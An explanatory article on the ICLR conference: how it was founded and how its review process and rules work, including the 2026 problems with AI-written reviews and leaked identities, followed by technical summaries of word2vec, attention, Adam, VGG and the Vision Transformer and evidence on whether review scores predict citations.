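# ICLR and the methods that made large-scale deep learning possible

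## What ICLR is and how papers are selected

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, often pronounced "eye-clear") is an annual academic conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs use data to get better at a task. It first met in 2013 and is now one of the three leading conferences in its field, along with NeurIPS and ICML. One claim about ICLR is that the methods behind today's large AI models debuted there, including word2vec, the VGG networks, attention for translation, the Adam optimizer and the Vision Transformer. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "debut" means, which in turn depends on how the conference works.

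All five methods concern neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training is the search for good parameter values. A program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and calculates for each parameter how quickly the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change, or slopes, together form the gradient. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error (new value = old value − step size × slope) and repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times.

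Two photographs of the same cat can differ in every pixel, so raw pixels are a poor basis for deciding what a picture shows. Representation learning means training a system to turn raw data, such as pixels or words, into numbers that make later tasks easier. Engineers used to design those numbers by hand. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and compute together. A new method can help with scaling by making it possible to train a bigger network, or by getting better results from the same compute.

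### Why LeCun and Bengio founded it

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, set up the conference in 2012, and the first meeting ran from 2 to 4 May 2013 in Scottsdale, Arizona. Bengio and LeCun wrote in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013* that people working on representation learning had "no common venue", although the subject mattered to vision, speech and language research. The big machine learning conferences had begun to accept work on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), but none specialised in it. LeCun had also run a yearly workshop at Snowbird from 1986 to 2012. According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment*, an account of the 2016 conference, ICLR continued that tradition with a workshop track for work in progress, alongside the more selective conference track. An early paper described as "presented at ICLR" may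 therefore have been in either track.

The founders' other motive was LeCun's quarrel with the way computer scientists published. LeCun, in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, a pamphlet from before the conference existed, argued that selective conferences reward small improvements on established methods and can hold up important ideas for years. His main exhibit was SIFT, David Lowe's technique for recognising objects in images. Two leading vision conferences, ICCV and CVPR, turned down early versions around 1997 and 1998, and ICCV accepted a later one in 1999 only as a poster. By LeCun's account the 2004 journal version became the most cited paper in all of engineering the year after it came out. (LeCun picked this case because it turned out so well, so it can't tell us how often reviewers bury a good idea.)

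LeCun's remedy was to separate distributing papers from evaluating them. Authors would post a paper in an open repository as soon as they thought it was ready. Groups of reviewers would then compete to find and rate the best work, publishing their reviews alongside it, and authors would respond with numbered revisions. ICLR adopted much of this but kept the single accept-or-reject verdict, which LeCun had wanted to make less important.

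### From submission to decision

In the 2016 round, authors submitted their papers on 12 November 2015 and posted them the same day on arXiv, a public repository for preprints (papers released before or without peer review). The organisers listed every submission on CMT, Microsoft's conference management site, where any registered user could read them. Members of the public could comment under their own names and award stars. Anonymous reviewers posted criticisms and a score out of ten. Authors then replied and improved their drafts during a long exchange, and the decisions followed on 4 February. LeCun wanted the extra time so that fewer papers would be rejected for missing citations or fixable notation.

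Zachary Lipton, the doctoral student who wrote the KDnuggets account, had one paper accepted that year and one rejected. He valued the openness most because it let anyone study nearly 900 reviews. He had read at most 20 before submitting. He was less impressed by public comment, since most papers received none.

The present process has the same outline. ICLR's call for papers for 2027 required authors to register an abstract by 18 September 2026 and upload the full paper by 25 September. ICLR's author guidelines limited the main text to nine pages, required a statement on the use of AI, and allowed but no longer required a copy on arXiv. Reviewers bid for papers based on the abstracts. Their reviews were due on 5 November and are unsigned but open to all on OpenReview, the website where ICLR submissions, reviews and decisions appear. Authors then had until 18 November to respond and revise.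 Software marks what they changed, and reviewers may ignore a revision that differs greatly from the original. The reviewers now confer in private with the area chairs, the researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, and decisions are due on 16 December.

Afterwards every submission, including rejected papers and those withdrawn after the deadline, stays online with its authors' names, reviews and comments. Authors may submit a rejected paper elsewhere.

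In 2016, review was single-blind, so reviewers could see the authors' names but authors could not see the reviewers'. ICLR switched to double-blind review some time after that round. For 2027, both sides are anonymous until the decision, though a reviewer who has already seen the preprint will know who wrote it. Decisions for 2013 appeared on OpenReview, the 2016 round ran on CMT, and by 2019 the conference was on OpenReview again. Finding out how reviewers received an early method may therefore mean looking in more than one place, and in single-blind years a famous name may have influenced the reviews.

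The founders made preprints part of ICLR's design from the start, so dating a method by the conference programme puts its debut too late. A method's debut is the date on which it became public in any form, sometimes long before the conference presentation. Even a 2016 author who posted on the last permitted day had a paper in circulation almost three months before the decision, and longer before the meeting, which usually falls in late April or early May.

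### From 67 submissions to about 60,000

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67 | 23 |
| 2018 | 1,013 | 337 |
| 2021 | 3,014 | 860 |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 |
| 2027 | about 60,000 (unofficial) | decisions due 16 December 2026 |

The 2027 figure of 60,000 comes from a social media post by Hiemstra (2026) on 8 October 2026. The post included a screenshot of another researcher, Denny Zhou, saying that ICLR had received more submissions than in all previous years combined. That looks right, since the known yearly counts from 2013 to 2026, with 2015 and 2016 missing, add up to 55,635. But the 60,000 may include invalid or incorrectly formatted papers, which the official 2026 count excludes.

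The acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. In its retrospective on the 2026 reviews, ICLR gives a rate of 27.4% of all 19,525 submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 of those, and the organisers rejected 779 for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 38.9% were accepted.

Submissions to ICLR rose by 68% in 2026, but the number of reviewers rose by only 18%. The fact sheet from ICLR (2026) lists 21,674 reviewers, up from 18,325 the year before. The number of area chairs roughly doubled, to 1,634.

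LeCun had named "a deluge of terrible papers" as the main way his system might fail, but he thought it unlikely because posting a paper would not by itself earn anyone credit. At ICLR, an acceptance does earn credit, which gives people a reason to submit.

### What went wrong in 2026

By November 2025 authors were complaining that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system that writes text) had written some of the reviews of their papers. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the result of running all the public reviews, about 70,000, through a detector that Pangram sells. The organisers considered such tools far from perfect and did not punish anyone based on a detector's result alone. They ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely machine-written, and left the area chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

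Invented references were easier to prove. The organisers used software to check each paper's citations against bibliographic databases and the web. It wrongly flagged many references, such as foreign titles that authors had translated, so at least three people checked a flagged paper before the chairs rejected it. ICLR had warned that month that it would reject papers whose authors hid extensive use of an LLM, and that it could reject the submissions of reviewers who posted fabricated claims.

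According to ICLR's timeline, the organisers learned on 27 November 2025 of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was already circulating. There were then reports of threats, harassment, attempted collusion and pressure on reviewers to change their scores. The chairs reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. They later found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but weak evidence that any one paper near the borderline was judged fairly. Because of the reset, the 2026 scores, unlike those of a normal year, don't reflect what reviewers thought after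 reading the authors' replies.

### The 2027 rules and the objections to them

For 2027 the organisers let reviewers use AI within limits. According to *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reviewers who use it must say so and submit both an assessment they wrote beforehand without AI and a full record of their exchange with the model. The article also collects authors' complaints about the first reviews. One reviewer had apparently asked what a standard deviation was, and another admitted to lacking the background to judge the paper. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin complained that AI reviewers can find a hundred limitations in any paper, including the best ever written, but seem unable to tell which are serious enough to reject it. These complaints are posts by annoyed authors, so they can't show how common bad reviews are.

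An experiment at ICML, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), provides better evidence on AI rules. It randomly assigned some reviewers to a total ban on LLMs and others to a policy that allowed limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions. But in a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those in the other group admitted to a use that their policy forbade. The experiment therefore measured the effect of announcing a rule, not the effect of having LLMs do the reviewing.

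The more contested change limited submissions in two ways. An author may appear on at most 20 papers, and on at most one paper whose team has no qualified reviewer, meaning someone with at least one acceptance at a listed conference or journal. In 2026, ICLR had excused such teams from supplying a reviewer. If any author is still over a limit at the final deadline, the organisers reject papers at random until everyone is within the limits.

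In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR's program chairs argue that papers need expert reviewers, that newcomers now far outnumber experts, and that AI lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" they cannot check themselves. About 20% of the 2026 submissions came from teams without a qualified reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. (That quarter would be more than 900 papers, but the retrospective gives 779 such rejections, so the two posts probably count from different totals.) The chairs also say that many papers from this group were excellent.

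Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper cap in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The cap's main use is to stop a qualified researcher from adding their name to dozens of newcomers' papers so that those papers avoid the other limit.

*Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, a mathematical analysis of submission caps written before ICLR introduced its rule, describes a fairness problem. With more than three authors, it may be impossible to reject papers for one person's excess without hurting innocent co-authors, and a junior researcher with a single paper would be hurt most. ICLR reduces this problem by flagging breaches at the abstract stage, when a team can still choose which paper to drop. The chairs concede other drawbacks. A scientist with a long record in another field counts as a newcomer, a student with several good papers held back by poor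 reviews elsewhere may have to choose one, and qualified researchers can now sell "gift" authorships.

If the figure of 60,000 is roughly right, the limits did not keep the total down. They cap the number of papers each newcomer can submit, but not the number of newcomers.

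## Five methods and what their first experiments showed

Each of the five papers removed an obstacle to using more data or a bigger network, though their methods have little in common technically. word2vec turns words into lists of numbers, attention started as an addition to a translation program, Adam is a rule for updating parameters, and VGG and the Vision Transformer are networks that recognise images. Two of the papers solved only part of the problem, and in each case a paper at another conference solved the rest.

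### word2vec

A program can store its vocabulary as a numbered list, but the numbers don't show how "France" relates to "Italy". Researchers had long known that a neural network could do better by giving each word a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusting the vectors during training until similar words had similar vectors. However, this training required a lot of computation. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier design trained on more than a few hundred million words.

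The standard network predicted a word from the N words before it. It looked up a vector of D numbers for each of them, passed these through a hidden layer (an intermediate layer of H units, each connected to every input) and then chose among the V words of the vocabulary. Arranging the vocabulary as a tree of yes-or-no choices cuts that last part to about log₂(V) calculations per unit. The cost per training word, counted as the number of parameters involved, is then:

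N·D + N·D·H + H·log₂(V)

The middle term, which comes from the hidden layer, is by far the largest. Mikolov and colleagues simply removed that layer. Their first model, CBOW, averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle, at this cost:

N·D + D·log₂(V)

With eight context words, D and H both 640 and a vocabulary of a million, the computational complexity drops from about 3.29 million to 17,900, a factor of about 180. A second model, Skip-gram, does the reverse and predicts the surrounding words from the middle one.

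To test the vectors, the team wrote 19,544 analogy questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?". The program calculates Greece − Athens + Oslo and looks for the nearest word, which counts only if it is exactly the expected one. CBOW gave these results on the questions that use only the 30,000 commonest words:

| Numbers per word | 24 million training words | 783 million training words |
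|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4% | 23.2% |
| 600 | 24.0% | 50.4% |

Using more data or longer vectors alone added about 10 points, while doing both added 37. Mikolov and colleagues conceded that this finding might seem trivial, but other groups at the time were training vectors of only 50 to 100 numbers on more and more text.

Computation also fell in practice, though by less than the formula suggests. On six billion words of news, the older kind of network took 14 days on 180 processor cores to learn vectors of 100 numbers, and scored 50.8% on the full test. CBOW took two days on 140 cores to learn vectors of 1,000 numbers, and scored 63.7%.

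Analogy tests make this kind of model look stronger than it is, though. On a test of choosing a sentence's missing word from five options, Skip-gram alone scored 48.0%, against 55.4% for the best existing system. A combination of the two reached 58.9%, a record. CBOW's averaging discards word order, and both models give a word the same vector in every sentence. Word2vec made it practical to learn from far more text by shrinking the network, but it offered no way to train a large one.

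### Attention

Translation depends on word order, and in 2014 neural machine translation used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. One network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and a second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector. A 50-word sentence therefore had to fit into a vector of the same size as a five-word sentence. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this bottleneck was why the networks translated long sentences badly.

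Their encoder keeps one vector for every source word instead. Before the decoder produces each word, a small scoring network rates how well each source vector matches the decoder's current state. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder receives the sum of the source vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Every step is a smooth calculation, so ordinary training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English one.

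The team trained English-to-French systems with and without attention, for about five days each, and measured them by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation:

| Longest training sentence | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

Without attention, translation quality fell steeply as the test sentences got longer. The attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, the system without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that meant "based on his state of health".

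This comparison is not quite a clean ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure what it contributes), because the attention model's encoder also read the source in both directions. But the advantage was greatest on long sentences, which fits the bottleneck explanation. The attention model also scored higher despite training more slowly. In the 50-word comparison, it completed fewer than half as many parameter updates in about the same time. Even with extra training, an attention model scored 28.45, below the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional translation system. It beat Moses only on sentences without rare words, which its 30,000-word vocabulary couldn't handle.

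Recurrence was still the larger obstacle to scaling. A recurrent network cannot process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it makes poor use of training chips, which are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, NeurIPS 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that replaces recurrence entirely with self-attention. Self-attention updates every word's vector at the same time, using the vectors of all the other words in the sentence. The number of consecutive steps it needs is therefore constant, while in a recurrent layer that number grows with the length of the sentence.

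Vaswani and colleagues credited the earlier mechanism and kept its outline of scores, softmax and weighted sum. They replaced the scoring network with a dot product (multiply two vectors number by number and add up the results), because chips do that extremely fast in bulk:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q, K and V are tables whose rows are vectors. Each row of Q (a query) belongs to a position that is collecting information. The query is compared with the rows of K (keys), and the weighted sum combines the rows of V (values). Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, stops long vectors from producing scores so large that training stalls.

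The smaller of the two main Transformer models scored 27.3 BLEU on English to German. The best earlier result, from a combination of several networks, was 26.36 and took about 23 times as much compute. This is much stronger evidence about scaling than anything in the 2014 paper. However, a Transformer compares every word with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Bahdanau and colleagues had warned that scoring every pair was fine for sentences of 15 to 40 words but might limit other uses. A Transformer translator can process words in parallel during training, but it still writes its output one word at a time.

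### Adam

Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer with Adam, an optimizer, or rule for updating a network's parameters. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses the same step size for every parameter. But gradients can differ enormously in scale across a network, so a step size that suits one layer may be far too large for another. Gradients are also noisy because each is computed from a small batch of examples.

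Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient squared:

m = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

The suggested settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects this at step t by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, and then updates the parameter θ with the corrected values:

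θ = θ − α·m/(√v + ε)

Here α is the step size, 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If two parameters have first gradients of 0.1 and 100, Adam's first step moves both by 0.001. For the first parameter, the corrected m is 0.1 and the corrected v is 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so the ratio is 1. For the second, the corrected values are 100 and 10,000, and the ratio is again 1. Plain SGD would have moved the second parameter a thousand times as far as the first. Without the correction, both of Adam's first steps would be about three times too long. Later in training, gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in m but not in v, so Adam takes shorter steps when the direction is uncertain.

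The experiments compared Adam with other optimizers on small problems, using a systematic search to tune each optimizer's settings. On film reviews represented by which of 10,000 words they contain, where most gradients are zero most of the time, Adam matched AdaGrad, which suits such data, and both beat SGD with momentum (SGD that also averages recent gradients). On a small convolutional image network, AdaGrad fell far behind, and Adam was only marginally better than SGD with momentum. The case for Adam was that it did well on all the problems with little adjustment, although it never beat the best alternative by much. The graphs track error on the training data, so they show how fast a network fits its examples but not how well it does on new ones.

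Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters on convex problems (those with a single valley, unlike the problem of training a neural network). *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), presented at ICLR 2018, showed that the proof was wrong because it assumed that Adam's effective step size never grows. The step size can grow because Adam divides by a smaller number after a large gradient fades from the average v.

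Their counterexample has one parameter, confined between −1 and 1. The slope of the error is, say, 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes add up to +1 per cycle, so the best value is −1, and SGD moves toward it. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam moves the parameter only about 1.05 step sizes in the right direction on the large slope, because that slope also raises v, which Adam uses to scale down the step. The two small slopes then move it 0.76 and 0.97 step sizes the wrong way, so Adam ends up at +1, the worst value. With a β₂ of 0.1, v mostly reflects the last few slopes, but Reddi and colleagues proved that similar examples exist for the settings people actually use, with a large slope that is bigger and rarer.

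Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far, so the effective step can't grow. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found and fixed a mistake in AMSGrad's proof also. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty extended the counterexample to every fixed pair of β₁ and β₂ in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They also note that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, and that the language models BERT and GPT-3 were both trained with Adam at settings the 2018 result already covered. Each counterexample is a problem constructed to make Adam fail at given settings, but an engineer working on a given problem can change the settings. The flaw is therefore serious for the theory, but nobody has shown that it matters much in practice.

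A different weakness mattered more to users: on image tasks, networks trained with Adam often did worse on new pictures than networks trained with SGD and momentum. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, a paper at ICLR 2019, blamed much of this on weight decay, the practice of pulling every parameter slightly towards zero so that the network doesn't fit its training data too closely. Software libraries did this by adding a term to the gradient. Adam then divided that term by √v too, so parameters with large gradients got less decay than the rest. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately:

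θ = θ − α·m/(√v + ε) − α·λ·θ

This reduced error on new images by about 15% in relative terms and made Adam competitive with SGD. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models, and Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained using AdamW with that value. Adam helped with scaling because people no longer had to tune step sizes layer by layer, but it requires storing two extra numbers for every parameter.

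### VGG

Image recognition relied on convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Earlier prize-winning networks used large filters, 11×11 or 7×7 pixels, in their first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, wanted to test the effect of depth alone, and needed a way to add layers without making the number of weights too large.

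"Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition" describes networks that use 3×3 filters throughout. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover a 5×5 area of the input, and three cover 7×7. If each layer takes in and puts out C channels (the separate maps of numbers it works on), three 3×3 layers need 3 × 9C² = 27C² weights, while one 7×7 layer needs 49C². The three-layer stack also applies three non-linear steps instead of one, so it can represent more complicated patterns.

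The team trained networks of increasing depth on ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses:

| Layers with weights | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10.4% |
| 13 | 9.9% |
| 16, including three 1×1 layers | 9.4% |
| 16, all filters 3×3 | 8.8% |
| 19 | 9.0% |

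The gains stopped at 16 layers. Training on pictures of varying size lowered the error to 8.1% for the 16-layer network and 8.0% for the 19-layer one, so the extra three layers still made almost no difference. Simonyan and Zisserman also tested the small filters by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in the 13-layer network with a single 5×5 layer. The share of pictures the network got wrong on its first guess rose by 7%.

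They suggested that deeper models might pay off with more data, but there were already signs of a different difficulty. To get the deep networks to train at all, they had first trained the 11-layer one and copied some of its layers across. (They later found that a better choice of random starting values made this unnecessary.)

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) addressed the training problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which appeared at CVPR 2016. In their residual networks, a block of layers calculates a correction F(x), and a residual connection adds it to the block's input x, so the output is x + F(x). A block that has nothing useful to contribute only needs to learn a correction near zero. This let them train a network with 152 layers, eight times the depth of VGG, with less computation per image. A combination of several residual networks reduced top-5 error to 3.57%,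 compared with 6.8% for VGG's best pair. The Transformer also has a residual connection around every attention step.

### The Vision Transformer

By 2020 Transformers dominated language, while large residual networks still led in vision. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so applying self-attention directly to them is impractical because it would mean comparing about 2.5 billion pairs. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16×16 pixels. The 196 patches make only about 38,000 pairs. Each patch is 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours). A learned table of weights converts these numbers to a vector, and the network adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. An almost unmodified Transformer then processes the patches like words in a sentence.

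Cordonnier and colleagues had already published a very similar model with 2×2 patches, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge. The later paper's contribution was to apply the idea at a larger scale.

Convolution has useful assumptions built in, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples. The team therefore pre-trained it (gave it a first round of general training) on three collections of labelled images, then trained it further on ImageNet and measured how often its first guess was right. They compared it with the residual networks from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019). Five people worked on both papers, so the baseline was unlikely to be weak.

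| Pre-training data | Images | Base model (86 million parameters) | Large model (307 million) | Against BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91% | 76.53% | BiT ahead |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% | Transformer catches up |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% | Transformer ahead |

On the smallest collection, the larger Transformer did worse than the smaller one, and convolutional networks beat both. On the largest, with 303 million images, the larger Transformer did better than the smaller one, and the Transformers beat the convolutional networks. In a second experiment, on random subsets of the largest collection, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a residual network of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million.

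A Large Vision Transformer reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, against 87.54% for the best BiT network, with about a fifteenth of the pre-training time on the same type of chip. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the two had different training schedules and optimizers, which could account for part of the difference in time. When they trained both kinds of network under controlled conditions, the Transformer needed a quarter to a half as much compute for equal performance, a smaller but still substantial saving. Its accuracy was still rising at the largest size they tried.

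In the same controlled study, hybrids that fed the output of a convolutional network into a Transformer did slightly better than pure Transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference disappeared at large ones. The assumptions built into convolution helped until there was enough data and compute to learn the same things from scratch. Few groups had that much data in 2020, and JFT-300M was Google's in-house collection.

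## Whether reviewers and early signals identified the important papers

Reviewers had to judge the five methods before anyone knew how they would turn out, using only the experiments and whatever they made of the authors' names. We can see their verdicts in how each paper was presented at ICLR. The papers the organisers rank highest are presented as orals, which are talks to the whole conference. A poster is a display that the authors stand beside to answer questions.

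| Method | First public | ICLR meeting | Gap | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 16 January 2013 | 2–4 May 2013 | 3½ months | Workshop poster |
| Attention | 1 September 2014 | 7–9 May 2015 | 8 months | Oral |
| VGG | 4 September 2014 | 7–9 May 2015 | 8 months | Oral |
| Adam | 22 December 2014 | 7–9 May 2015 | 4½ months | Poster |
| Vision Transformer | early October 2020 | 3–7 May 2021 | 7 months | Oral |

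Only the Vision Transformer paper first appeared on ICLR's submission site, OpenReview, which listed it without names in early October 2020. A signed preprint followed later that month. The anonymity was weak, because the experiments used an image collection that belonged to Google. The other four papers first appeared as preprints. Their authors may have posted some of them in order to submit them to ICLR, but anyone could read them before the meeting. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) was already applying attention to image captions in February 2015, three months before the translation paper's talk.

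VGG had also been tested publicly before ICLR's reviewers assessed it. Simonyan and Zisserman entered it in the 2014 ImageNet contest, whose organisers scored every entry on pictures with hidden labels. It came first at locating objects and second at naming them, and the results were out by September 2014.

Anyone who relied on the conference programme would have heard about these methods three to eight months late, so the meetings did not launch them. ICLR's submission process launched one of them, and arguably some of the others.

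### The reviews of word2vec

Of the five, word2vec had the least favorable reception. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* lists 67 submissions that year, of which 23 were accepted to the conference track, 32 went to the workshop track and 12 were rejected. ICLR turned word2vec down for the conference track, but Mikolov and colleagues presented it as a workshop poster, so accounts that say ICLR rejected it are only partly right. A place in the workshop track did not always mean rejection from the conference track, because some authors had aimed for the workshop from the start, with papers of two or three pages.

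The reviewers accepted that the models were fast. Their main objections were that the paper overstated the models' novelty and didn't compare them enough with similar simple models, particularly those of Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. One reviewer also complained that a test solved by adding and subtracting vectors favours a linear model.

These were fair criticisms. Word2vec's main step was to remove a layer from a known design, and the analogy test rewards vectors that add up neatly. People also discovered later that every word in the test appears in at least two of the four positions, which helps a program narrow down the answer. But a method can be unoriginal and tested on a benchmark that favors it, and still be the first one that people can run on billions of words. The reviewers mostly judged how large an intellectual advance the paper made, which turned out to be a poor guide to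 how many people would use the result.

The reviewers were also judging an earlier draft than the one people now cite. Mikolov and colleagues posted the first version on 16 January 2013 and the last on 7 September, four months after the meeting. A revision on 7 March, around the time reviews were arriving, tripled the size of the manuscript file. The final version is probably better than the one the reviewers first saw, and they may deserve credit for some of the improvement.

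Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues submitted a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, to NeurIPS the same year. It made Skip-gram faster and more accurate, partly by skipping many occurrences of very common words, and extended it to phrases such as "Air Canada". In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer called it "a good paper" but found it puzzling that the vectors could be added meaningfully. Another described the improvements as somewhat ad hoc. A third recommended acceptance, but would not call the contributions significantly original.

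Two of the three reviewers also criticized the comparison with older word vectors, because Skip-gram had trained on up to 30 times more text. The authors replied that they weren't claiming an advantage on equal data. They argued that Skip-gram was the best choice because its speed let people train it on much more data. The reviewers wanted to know which method learned more from the same text, while the authors cared about which one gave the best vectors in the end. The authors' question is more useful to someone interested in scaling, though the reviewers were right that the table didn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra text.

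Reviewers at both conferences doubted the work's originality and its comparisons. One conference gave it a workshop poster and the other put it in the main programme, but the follow-up was a different and more developed paper, so the different decisions are weak evidence that the two sets of reviewers disagreed.

### RoBERTa and Mamba

ICLR has also rejected papers that became influential. Facebook's RoBERTa was Google's BERT retrained for longer, on more text and with better settings, and it did much better than the original. ICLR rejected the paper for its 2020 conference, and the main complaint was limited novelty. The paper remained a preprint, but RoBERTa became one of the standard language models of the next few years.

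Mamba, a network design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, needs much less computation than a Transformer on long texts because its computation grows only in proportion to the length. ICLR rejected the paper for 2024 with scores of 8, 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. Critics wanted results on a standard set of long-input tests and more evidence beyond next-word prediction accuracy. Later that year the paper appeared at COLM, a new conference on language models, and won an outstanding paper award. Companies have since built models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

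If the two rejections were mistakes, they were mistakes of different kinds. RoBERTa's result was solid, and the reviewers were right that it contained few new ideas. It was important because it showed that BERT had been undertrained, and judging papers on novelty penalises that sort of finding. Mamba's reviewers doubted the evidence, and it is reasonable to ask for more tests of a new design even when the design turns out to be good. We can't tell from these two cases how often reviewers miss important work, because people remember them for what happened afterwards.

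### Do review scores predict influence?

The best evidence on reviewers' consistency comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Most submissions to a selective conference would be rejected by any committee, so this figure understates how much the two disagreed about which papers to accept. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%, so the real process was better than chance, but not hugely.

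Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report the 2021 repeat of the experiment. The committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed in a second run. Their analysis suggests that a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary, which is a reason for caution about reading much into the choice of orals.

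Even committees that agree with each other may be bad at identifying important papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) tested this by looking up the 2014 submissions seven years later. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that had since come out elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers is partly a statistical effect, because their scores are all fairly high and a correlation is harder to detect over a narrow range. But a forecaster who looks only at accepted papers has the same difficulty.

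For ICLR itself, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, studied submissions from 2017 to 2020 and found only a weak link between scores and citations. A newer compilation, *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), gives citations by decision. (A spotlight ranks between an oral and a poster.)

| ICLR decision | Papers | Mean citations | Median citations |
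|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 490 | 452.9 | 23.5 |
| Spotlight | 1,143 | 84.0 | 15 |
| Poster | 9,290 | 121.6 | 12 |
| Rejected | 17,379 | 23.7 | 1 |

Median citations rise from rejected papers to posters, spotlights and orals. The median oral has about twice as many citations as the median poster, and the median rejected paper has hardly any. The means follow this order much less closely because a few papers dominate them. The Vision Transformer paper alone, with 62,867 citations, accounts for 28% of all citations to orals. Posters have a higher mean than spotlights because they include several very highly cited papers, such as the AdamW paper with 27,890. One rejected paper has 19,629 citations.

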